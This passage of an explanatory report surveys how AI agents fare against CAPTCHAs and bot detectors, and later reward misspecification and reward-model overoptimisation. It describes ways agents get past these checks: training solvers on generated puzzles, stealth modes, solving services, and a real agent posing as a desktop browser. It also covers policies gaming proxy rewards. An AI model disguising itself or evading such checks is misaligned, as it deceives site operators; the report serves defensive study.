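For 25 of the families, a program generates each puzzle together with its answer, so a site can produce as many as it needs without paying anyone to label them. The test set contains 519 puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of them, and three other models solved between 0.9% and 1.3%. The researchers tested the two most expensive models on a subset of 135 puzzles, where GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.0%. People with a computing background solved 98.8% of the puzzles they tried.

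Some of this gap comes from how the team chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of 20 trial puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten. Gemini 3 Flash's low scores are therefore partly a result of the selection. The other models' scores are better evidence because those models weren't used to choose the puzzles, though models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses.

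The agents received a still screenshot at each step, which may also explain some of their failures. Ten of the families use animations, and in some of these a shape stands out from the background only while it moves. The model might have recognised that movement in a video. All eight of GPT-5.2's successes came from the 17 families without animations, but it solved only 9.4% of those puzzles, so still screenshots explain only part of the result.

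More reasoning helped Gemini 3 Flash a little, raising the share of puzzles it solved from 0.6% on its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% on its highest. Liu and colleagues concluded that the main obstacles were seeing and acting. In one jigsaw, the agent looked at the right area but pressed "Submit" without dragging any pieces. The researchers also found that an agent's success on a family of puzzles was almost unrelated to how many steps it took or how much it reasoned. This is weak evidence, because the agent failed every puzzle in most families, so its success rate hardly varied from family to family.

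#### What an attack would cost

Five of the six models broke this test by the standard that Bursztein and colleagues used for text puzzles, which counts a 1% success rate as a break. Liu and colleagues argue that the cost would still protect a site. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run on its 135 puzzles, or about $23 per attempt and $390 per success. The slower models also needed between 16 and 77 minutes for a puzzle that took people 31 seconds on average.

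An attacker would avoid the most expensive model, however. According to the same figures, Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50. That is about 1.3 cents per attempt and 39 cents per success, a thousandth of GPT-5.2's cost. It is still much more than a solving service charges for existing puzzles, so attackers facing the new ones would probably go back to human workers, as they did with FunCaptcha in 2023.

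An average across puzzle families also hides which ones are easiest to solve. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only four of its 135 puzzles, but those included three of the five ordinary jigsaws it tried. If a site lets visitors ask for a different puzzle, an attacker can keep asking until a jigsaw appears.

#### Hints and human performance

In another experiment, the team gave Gemini 3 Flash one hint for each puzzle family. A stronger model had written the hints after reading the code that generates and marks the puzzles. Overall success doubled from 3.2% to 6.4% because success in "Red Dot", which requires timed clicks on dots as they appear, rose from 15% to 100%. Gains and losses across the other 26 families roughly cancelled out.

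The experiment partly follows the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, under which a test must hold even against someone who knows how it works. Most puzzle families held against a model that received advice. A model trained on the puzzles would be harder to stop, but Liu and colleagues did not train one.

The human results also depend on who takes the test. Eight people without a computing background each tried one puzzle from every family and solved 85.2% of them. Their scores ranged from 92.6% down to 66.7%, the score of a participant in their eighties. A pass is about 14 times as likely from one of these people as from an agent that passes 5.9% of the time, which helps a site tell them apart. But the site would turn away about one in seven of these visitors on the first attempt. Some families are also slow to solve, and one takes people two minutes on average.

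### Checking the actions as well as the answer

The puzzles described so far check only the final answer. HLL, which Song and colleagues published in June 2026, also checks how the agent reached it. One of its ten puzzle types is text, which four leading models solved every time. The others require the agent to align a slider, complete a jigsaw, click icons in order, click parts of a photograph in order, choose pictures by category, find a missing patch, restore a scrambled image, rearrange a board or solve a small logic problem.

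Song and colleagues tested eight models on plain puzzles and then made the conditions harder in three ways. They placed the puzzle on a cluttered web page, made the puzzle itself more difficult, or checked the record of the agent's actions. Only five types have a hard variant and only eight have an action check, so the table includes each model's plain score on those same eight types:

| Model | Plain, ten types | Cluttered page, ten types | Hard variants, five types | Plain, eight types | Action check, same eight types |
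|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
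| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

On plain puzzles, the weaker models often misread the image. Mid-ranked models tended to find the right target but click or drag in the wrong place. The strongest models failed mainly on tasks with several dependent steps. Even Claude Opus 4.6 clicked icons in the right order only 55.5% of the time.

The hard variants demand more precision or add more lookalikes. A slider, for example, has a smaller handle and must stop closer to the target. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 98% on the plain versions of those five types, so the extra difficulty lowered its score by about 36 percentage points. The drop from 90% to 62% understates that effect.

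#### How the check works

During each attempt, HLL records events such as the start, path and end of a drag, the position of every click and each change to a board. The agent passes only if its answer is correct and this record satisfies the rules for that type of puzzle. The score for an attempt is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

success = (answer is correct) × (record is acceptable)

The check can reject a correct answer if the record lacks the actions needed to produce it, or if a dragged piece jumps across the screen without passing through the points between. It can also reject an answer if the clicks land at almost exactly the same offset from the centre of every target, which is more regular than a person's aim. Other reasons for rejection are that the agent repeats the same wrong attempt or that a board changes in a way no single legal move allows.

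The check changed the ranking. If each model found the right answer as often with the check as without it, only about 27% of Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers passed, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's success rate fell from 98% to 10% on sliders and from 96.5% to zero on scrambled images, but only from 63% to 60% on the board puzzle, so the effect depends heavily on the type of puzzle and the rule applied to it.

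Small differences in these scores mean little. Qwen-Max did better with the check than without it, and GPT-5.4's score on scrambled images rose from 36.5% to 50.25%. Adding a requirement cannot make the same attempts more successful, so the changes must come from differences between the runs.

It is also unclear how much the check would help a website. People who repeat a mistake or use unusual equipment might fail it too. HLL reports no results for people, so there is no human pass rate with which to calculate the likelihood ratio. Some puzzle types also compare the submitted answer with the last recorded state of the page, but Song and colleagues say this safeguard does not correspond to a realistic defence on a live site.

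The models had not practised satisfying these rules, either. Guo and colleagues showed that training on recordings of human drags can produce movements that slider puzzles accept. A low score under HLL's check therefore shows that a general-purpose agent does not produce an acceptable record by default, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent could learn to.

### Evidence from live puzzles and newer models

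Benchmarks use simulated puzzles, so their results may not match how agents perform on real websites. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* describes a test on Google's public demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, where every attempt brought up a picture grid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. The test had 75 trials in all, which suggests 25 per model, so Claude's lead over Gemini would be a single trial.

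GPT-5 did worst partly because it reasoned for too long, repeatedly selecting and deselecting the same squares until the puzzle expired. All three models solved at most 2% of the puzzles in which a single photograph filled the grid, and they tended to select rectangles whatever the shape of the object. When reCAPTCHA replaced a picture they had clicked, they often treated this as an error and tried to undo their choice.

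Roundtable sells systems for proving that a user is human, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs fail. But its results are less damaging to reCAPTCHA than those for dedicated image solvers, which passed more than 90% of sessions using small, free models. A general-purpose agent may therefore do worse than a program built for one puzzle.

CAPTCHA suppliers have the opposite interest. In a company blog post, hCaptcha (2026) claimed that its puzzles remained highly effective because it uses many kinds and quickly changes or discards any that programs start to solve. It said that attack traffic regularly fell by 70% to 90% after sites adopted its paid service. The post gives no pass rates for people or programs. The drop may also be due to the service's invisible checks rather than its puzzles, or to attacks subsiding on their own, since companies often buy protection during an unusually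 heavy attack. Ousat and colleagues found that one solving service passed hCaptcha's hard setting in all 100 trials. hCaptcha's claim could still be true if the solving service's price or delay deters most attackers.

One incident suggests that puzzles can still slow a strong model. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a 2026 security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent much of a 1,022-page transcript trying to open an account and upload software to a public site. A CAPTCHA was among the obstacles that stumped it, though Anthropic says it did eventually register.

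There is less evidence about models newer than those in HLL. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) discusses the Mythos 5 episode alongside unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game of mock CAPTCHAs. If the reports are accurate, the model can handle a wide range of unfamiliar puzzles. However, the game differs from a protected website because players can work out some of its rules by trial and error. Neither case provides a pass rate, and HLL's scores are best read as results for the models available in early 2026.

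### A generated test is also a training environment

Sites benefit from puzzles that a program can generate and mark. Each visitor can get a new puzzle, so nobody can pass by looking up old answers, and staff don't have to label pictures. But such puzzles also suit reinforcement learning, which needs a large supply of tasks and an automatic score for each attempt. Luo et al. and Liu et al. both describe CAPTCHA solving in standard reinforcement learning terms, with a reward for passing. They used this description to test agents, but a developer can also use it to train them.

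In *CaptchaMind* (May 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote programs to generate eight types of puzzle modelled on commercial CAPTCHAs and earlier benchmarks. The tasks included adding up dice, aligning a slider and finding a matching pair of connected icons. The programs produced 16,000 puzzles for training and 1,600 for testing. Fifty volunteers tried to tell the generated puzzles from real ones and were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

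The generator labelled each puzzle it made with the answer and the position of every important object, so the labels also covered the steps towards the answer. Earlier attackers, such as Plesner and colleagues, had to collect and label their examples themselves.

#### Training the solver

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small, openly available model that can read images. In the first stage it learned to imitate correct solutions to half of the training puzzles. In the second it practised on the other half by reinforcement learning, with a reward that could have three parts:

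R = R_process + R_feedback + R_outcome

The model earns an outcome reward for solving the puzzle, a feedback reward for a correct intermediate action, such as clicking the right icon next, and a process reward for finding the relevant parts of the image before acting. For the process reward, the model draws boxes around what it considers important and must find at least half of the regions in the generator's records. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a recorded box is more than 80% of the area that the two boxes cover together. The researchers used this part only for the two puzzle types on which imitation had worked badly.

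They then removed parts of the training to see how much each contributed:

| Training | Average, eight types | Matching connected icons | Selecting pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 82.9% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Imitation only | 68.1% | 49.0% | 14.0% |
| Without the process reward | 78.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| Without the feedback reward | 80.0% | 70.5% | 58.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 25.6% | 31.0% | 11.5% |

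Reinforcement learning helped most where imitation had failed. Success at selecting pictures rose from 14% to 71%, while success on the slider puzzle, already at 91%, hardly changed. The process reward mattered mainly for the two puzzle types that used it.

Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest among the general-purpose models tested on the same puzzles, at 47.4%. Teoh and colleagues' agent system, Halligan, scored 54.7%. The comparison favours CaptchaMind because it was trained on thousands of puzzles from the same generators and the general-purpose models were already old by May 2026. The results still show that training can make a small model better at these puzzles than much larger ones.

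The more important result for websites is that CaptchaMind solved 71.0% of 100 screenshots from commercial CAPTCHA services after training only on imitation puzzles. Wang and colleagues tested only the visual part of the task, so a live site could still have rejected CaptchaMind based on its behaviour or browser.

In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, a second group (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage from synthetic puzzles. They sorted the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites into 18 categories and weighted each category by how often an agent would probably encounter it. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on synthetic puzzles, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model in the comparison, by 9.4% on the weighted pass rate.

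#### How low a pass rate must be to prevent learning

A pass rate low enough to protect a site can still be high enough to train an agent. In CaptchaMind's training, the agent attempts each puzzle eight times, and the learning rule compares the rewards and makes the better attempts more likely. If the agent is rewarded only for solving the puzzle, eight failures all earn the same reward, so the rule has no better attempt to reinforce. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the pass rate.

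| Pass rate before training | Puzzles with at least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5.9% | 39% |
| 14% | 70% |

The 5.9% row is GPT-5.2's average on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, and 14% is CaptchaMind's success rate at selecting pictures when its reinforcement learning began. If success were equally likely on every puzzle, a 5.9% rate would produce a success to learn from on more than a third of them. In 20 of the 27 puzzle families, however, GPT-5.2 solved none of the five puzzles it tried, so practice alone might teach it little there.

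A generator offers a way around that problem because it already has the answers. A developer can turn them into worked examples, as the CaptchaMind team did, and begin reinforcement learning once the model has solved some puzzles by imitating them. Generators usually have difficulty settings, so the developer can also start with easier puzzles. Liu and colleagues' selection process also identifies which tasks to practise, because it keeps the puzzles that are easy for people but hard for a current model.

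Keeping a puzzle generator secret protects a site less than it seems to. CaptchaMind's success on real screenshots shows that an attacker may not need the original generator, since a reasonable imitation was enough for most of the puzzles. Secrecy would help more with a family of puzzles whose rules outsiders cannot easily reproduce, but visitors have to understand those rules to pass.

The site's other option is to introduce new families of puzzles. A program can generate endless jigsaws, but once a model has learned to do jigsaws, another thousand of them offer little protection. Someone has to think of a different task, confirm that people can do it and check that current agents cannot. Liu and colleagues needed people for much of that work, and their generators automated only the production of puzzles within each family. How long a new family stays effective depends on how much a model's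 earlier training carries over to it. CaptchaMind scored 71% on real puzzles, but these were familiar types with some unfamiliar variations and styles, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on a task that requires a new skill.

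## Checking where a visitor comes from instead of what it can do

New puzzles give a site only a small lead over agents that can practise on them. Many defenders now try to find out what software, device or account a visitor is using and who is responsible for it, rather than testing whether the visitor can do what a person can.

Better AI models do not automatically weaken this kind of evidence. A model that can solve any jigsaw still cannot sign a request without the right cryptographic key. But attackers can copy, borrow or buy some of the evidence, such as the established Google accounts that raise an agent's risk score.

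### Traits of the browser and connection

A website can learn a lot about a visitor without showing a puzzle. The IP address indicates which network the visitor is using. The first message of an encrypted connection lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports, and this list differs between programs. Once the page has loaded, its code can read the browser version, screen size and number of processor cores. Combining such traits to recognise a device or program is called fingerprinting.

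Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how well defences and fingerprinting work against web agents. They built nine test sites with different defences and sent six agents to them, along with older scraping and automation software. Most of the agents had to fill in a form. The researchers also visited the sites themselves, to provide a human comparison. The four defences that separated the agents most clearly were reCAPTCHA v3, an open-source CAPTCHA called Prosopo, Cloudflare's Turnstile and Cloudflare's free tools for blocking bots:

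| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile | Cloudflare's blocking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, with Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Stopped | Passed |
| Skyvern | Stopped | Timed out | Passed | Passed |
| BrowserUse | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Passed |
| BrowserUse, stealth mode | Stopped | Stopped | Passed | Stopped |
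| Crawl4AI | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Stopped |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Passed |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome also passed both sites that combined several defences. The table shows only whether an agent got through, not how often.

reCAPTCHA v3 accepted BrowserUse and Crawl4AI in their ordinary modes but rejected both in their stealth modes, which are supposed to hide signs of automation. Crawl4AI identified itself as an older browser than the one it was running, a mismatch that a site could detect. BrowserUse's stealth mode sent almost all its traffic through data centres, whereas its ordinary cloud mode mostly used addresses that looked like home connections. Cloudflare's blocking tools, however, stopped Crawl4AI in its ordinary mode and admitted it in stealth mode.

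#### Telling the agents apart

To find the most revealing traits, Fayolle and colleagues gave each value of each trait a score for each tool:

score = (share of the tool's visits with the value) × (share of other tools' visits without it)

ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and no other tool ever did, so that value scored 1 × 1 = 1. A value that appeared in all of one tool's visits and half of all other visits would score 0.5.

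The researchers then trained a classifier to sort visits by tool, with human visits as a separate category. They trained it on 80% of 1,370 visits and tested it on the rest:

| Evidence | Visits sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Encryption settings | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser traits | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The 99.3% measures how well a site can recognise tools it has already catalogued. The test visits came from the same tools and computers as the training visits, and several tools changed noticeably during the four months of the study. The human visits all came from two Linux computers running Chrome or Firefox. Ordinary visitors are far more varied, and the study does not estimate how many of them the classifier would mistake for agents.

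This helps explain how two agents could pass every defence and still be recognisable. Both ran on the user's own computer, so they shared its IP address and often its encryption settings. Finer browser traits identified them, but only to someone who had already recorded those traits for each agent.

Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 rejected agents without an established account, but on Fayolle and colleagues' site it accepted even standard automation software. The university's network may have had a good reputation, which is the reason the researchers give for Cloudflare's blocking tools letting simple scrapers through.

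#### Turnstile

Turnstile relies heavily on these traits. It checks in the background how the browser runs code and what the device looks like, and usually asks the visitor to click a checkbox at most. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, Turnstile rejected the Skyvern agent when it used its own automated browser but accepted it when it used an ordinary copy of Chrome.

A solving service can also supply what Turnstile checks for. Ousat and colleagues tested seven services, and the six that offered to solve Turnstile passed it in all 100 trials. Their median time was 14 seconds for the checkbox version and 17 for the invisible one. Turnstile did better against some agents than against these services.

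### Detector makers' own tests

Companies that sell detectors also publish comparisons, which tend to favour their own products. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares the company's detector, Proof of Human, with reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile. Three kinds of program (simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents) each carried out five web tasks ten times, which gave 150 sessions per detector and 750 in all.

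The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of the programs. Roundtable's product came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, with FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile last. With 150 sessions, chance could move a result of 87% by about five percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap between first and last. But the ranking depends on which programs Roundtable chose, and Roundtable built the test knowing what its own detector measures.

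Roundtable attributes the gap to how much each product relies on behaviour. The two lowest-ranked products mainly check the device and network, which look normal when an agent runs in a real browser. Agents still behave differently from people, clicking too precisely and typing too evenly. Fayolle and colleagues identified every agent from device and network traits alone, but they had labelled examples of each one to learn from.

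The test included no people, so it cannot show how many people each detector would reject. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 visits come from programs, and a detector catches 87 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 900 human visits, it wrongly flags nine, but at 20% it wrongly flags 180, about twice the number of program visits it catches. Roundtable acknowledges this gap and also acknowledges that nobody tuned the programs to evade a particular detector.

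Resemble AI, another vendor, reported an even larger lead. It said its product caught at least 98.8% of the agents that six other tools mostly missed, according to *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave neither a sample size nor the rate at which its product mistook people for agents. The 98.8% figure is little evidence of accuracy by itself, because a detector that labelled every visitor an agent would catch 100%.

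### Signed requests

Fingerprinting is most useful when a visitor is hiding what it is. An agent with nothing to hide can identify itself by name, but any other program can send the same name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, adds a cryptographic signature that an impostor cannot produce.

Meunier (2025) presented two early drafts to web-standards developers in May 2025. Both drafts build on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web requests. A later draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), had authors from Cloudflare and Google. By September 2026 the proposal had become a working-group draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

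The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key. In the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a header called Signature-Agent lets the site find the directory. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Under RFC 9421, a signature can cover the site's address and include an expiry time, which makes a copied signature much less useful.

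A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request, but not who the agent is working for, whether that person is honest, or whether the agent will behave well. The signature's value to a site depends on the operator's record. An operator that wants sites to keep admitting its agent has a reason to restrict what users can do with it, and some already do. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, declined to fill in the login forms in Ousat and colleagues' tests.

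A new operator has no track record, and a valid signature doesn't show that it can be trusted, because an attacker can also create and publish keys. If sites respond by admitting only a short list of well-known operators, small developers will have trouble launching agents.

Signing also brings an agent little benefit while sites admit unsigned agents just as readily. Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents and found only ChatGPT Agent identifying itself with signature headers. Turnstile left it waiting indefinitely, probably because of something in its headers, though they do not say whether the signature was responsible. The two agents that passed everything looked much more like ordinary browsers.

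### Vouching for a device

Device attestation relies on the hardware's manufacturer instead of the agent's operator. Apple introduced one form, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. When a site asks for a token, the device contacts Apple, which checks that the device is genuine. A separate issuer that trusts Apple's check then signs a token, which the device passes to the site.

The site learns that the visitor has a genuine device, but not which one. The issuer must also be unable to recognise the token later, or it could help sites track people. A *blind signature* prevents this by letting the issuer sign the token without seeing it.

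A small example shows how. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. (With numbers this small, anyone could also work out the secret seventh power. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.)

1. The device chooses 5 as its token and 2 as a random number to hide it. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
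2. The issuer calculates 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28, and returns 28.
3. The device divides by its random number, 2, and gets 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. The site receives 5 and 14. It calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the site saw only 5 and 14. Because the device chose the hiding number at random, the issuer cannot match the two pairs.

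Fayolle and colleagues expect future defences to use such hardware-backed evidence more. But a genuine device does not guarantee a human user. Claude for Chrome runs as an extension in its user's own browser, so a check on the computer alone could succeed while the agent was clicking.

Attestation can still make abuse more expensive, because an attacker needs real devices and the system can limit how many tokens each one gets. If a $100 phone yields 10,000 tokens, each token costs one cent, ten times as much as a CAPTCHA answer bought at $1 per thousand. A stricter limit raises the cost to attackers but may also affect people who browse heavily. Sites that require attestation would turn away people whose devices or browsers do not support it.

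### Personhood credentials

A device token shows that someone owns a phone, but one person can own many phones. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues describe a credential that would let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would check each person once and give them at most one credential.

The credential would contain a secret that stays with its holder. When the holder visits a site, their device can combine the secret with the site's name to calculate a pseudonym that is the same on every visit but unrelated to the holder's pseudonyms on other sites. The device also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing the secret or which credential it is.

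The site can therefore limit each person to one account, or ban someone and keep them from returning under a new name. It does not learn who the person is or what they do on other sites, and should not be able to find out by comparing records with the issuer.

The proof shows that a real person enrolled at some point, not that the person is at the keyboard now. People could let an agent use their credential, lend it to a friend or sell it, and thieves could steal it. Because each person gets only one credential, doing this on a large scale would be expensive. If a site allows one account per credential and people will rent theirs out for $5, a million fake accounts would cost $5 million, compared with $1,000 for a million CAPTCHA answers. The $5 is only an assumption, and a poor or desperate person might accept much less.

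A corrupt or careless issuer could create credentials for nonexistent people or refuse them to real ones. A single issuer would have great power over who can take part in online life. Having several would reduce that power but weaken the limit on credentials per person, because someone who enrols with five issuers could hold five credentials.

People without identity documents or a suitable device might be unable to enrol. They would lose little if the credential were one of several ways to prove oneself, but a great deal if most sites required it. Others might hesitate to speak freely when using a credential issued by their government, even if its mathematics protected them. Adler and colleagues themselves discuss problems of access, free expression and concentrated power.

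#### Private Access Control Tokens

A related project would rely on organisations that already know their users. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site with "strong knowledge of 'personhood'" would issue anonymous tokens to a visitor's browser. The browser could present them to other sites as evidence that a person is involved, without letting the sites track the visitor.

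Nobody has yet settled what counts as strong knowledge, as TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) points out. A bank that has checked a customer's passport knows more about that person than a forum that has seen the same account for a month. The criteria could make some browsers less likely to receive tokens, although the proposal is meant not to exclude any device or browser. PACT is also supposed to cover agents acting for a person, so a token would not necessarily mean that a person is doing the browsing. In the announcement, the companies commit to developing the protocol and submitting it for standardisation, but they give no test results.

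### When the program is welcome

CAPTCHAs treat every program as unwanted. That made sense when programs mostly sent spam or opened fake accounts, but an agent may now be buying a train ticket for a customer. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 visits, 600 from people, 300 from agents working for customers and 100 from abusive programs. A perfect CAPTCHA would block 400 visits, three quarters of which the shop wanted.

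Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, estimates that bots make up about 56% of web traffic, according to TechSpot. The true share may be higher, because detection systems count only programs that identify themselves or match a known pattern, according to Fortune (2026). They can therefore miss agents that browse like people.

Figures from the security company Cequence suggest that most visits by recognised agents are harmless. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a sample of 281,627 agent visits across five industries in October 2026. In 85% of them, the agent read pages or compared products. In about one in seven, it booked, bought, signed in or managed an account, which is where an impostor could do the most damage.

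Two of the company's cases show why a site cannot rely on what a visitor claims to be. In one week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed, because attackers were using the agent's name while trying stolen passwords. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits in the whole five-industry sample.

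The second case was the reverse, a real agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser while visiting a telecom company's sites. Its traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks, as it signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

A browser update exposed the agent's traffic. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the agent's traffic switched almost entirely within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated a whole fleet of browsers. No single visit would have revealed this pattern. The company classified more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious and let the traffic continue under monitoring.

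Signatures would help with the first case, since the attackers could not have signed as the real agent. They would help with the second only if the operator chose to sign. Some businesses are also building separate interfaces for agents, which could reduce the need to imitate a person's browser. Fortune lists Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among the companies that offer agents text-command tools for their services.

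#### Google Fraud Defense

In April 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a broader service called Fraud Defense. Zhen (2026) writes in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that the service aims to check the legitimacy of "bots, humans, and AI agents". Google moved existing reCAPTCHA customers to it automatically.

The service identifies agents using Web Bot Auth and older methods. A site can then set rules that combine an agent's identity with its type of automation and its risk score. For example, it could let a recognised shopping agent compare prices but ask for further proof before a purchase. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments and changes to account control, and judging a visit by what the visitor does. The attackers at the marketplace could have chosen any name, but trying stolen passwords would still have produced repeated failed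 sign-ins.

When Fraud Defense flags possible fraud by an agent, the site can check for a person by showing a QR code, which people normally scan with a phone. Google calls this challenge resistant to AI and says it is meant to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile. Zhen gives no pass rates or costs to compare with those of older CAPTCHAs. An AI model can easily read a QR code, so any protection must come from the phone or the person holding it. A program might forward the code to a paid worker, as solving services do with puzzles, unless Google can tell that the phone and the browser belong to different people.

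## How raters, reward models and automated tests fare against stronger policies

Signatures and credentials help a website identify its visitors, but a developer training a policy already knows where every output comes from and needs to find out whether it is good. A reward source helps with this only while it accepts good outputs more often than bad ones.

That advantage could shrink for two reasons. A more capable policy may find exploits that a weaker one would miss. Longer training against the same reward source may also push any policy towards outputs that the source scores wrongly, much as agents learned to raise their reCAPTCHA scores over months of practice. In commercial models, greater capability and longer training usually occur together, because developers give their newest models more reinforcement learning. Two studies from 2022 come closer to separating their effects.

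### Larger policies and flawed rules

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied capability in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, the video game Riverraid and insulin treatment for a diabetic patient. For each simulation, they defined a true reward and one or more proxies that differed from it in a known way. They trained policies on the proxies, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and then scored the policies on the true reward.

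| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as policies grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No drop |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Abrupt drop |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No drop |
| COVID | No political cost | Abrupt drop |
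| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No drop |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Gradual drop |

In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stops on the ramp and the others continue at 30, the average is 27, even though the tenth car never reaches its destination. Small policies merged, but larger ones stopped the car, which raised the average speed and made the average commute much longer.

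The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions before hospitals showed any strain. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the public would have faced strict rules with no visible reason for them, a political downside that the proxy left out.

An abrupt drop in the true reward is hard to predict, because the reward can stay high across a range of policy sizes and then collapse when a slightly larger policy finds a different strategy. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have given much warning either, since the correlation was positive in most of the simulations, including some in which the larger policies did harm.

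More capable policies did not do worse on the true reward when the proxy required the same skill. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the player for staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored more points. The insulin result depends on whose interests define the true reward. Larger policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $0.32 per unit and $1,350 per emergency visit, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger policy.

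Pan and colleagues treated longer training as another form of capability, but one of their results suggests considering it separately from policy size. When the proxy reward in Riverraid put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as policies grew, but it rose and then fell as a policy was trained for longer.

### More optimisation against the same reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human raters would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and defined its score as true quality.

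The gold model scored pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to see how good the answers really were.

They tried two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the policy stays the same but writes n answers to each prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy.

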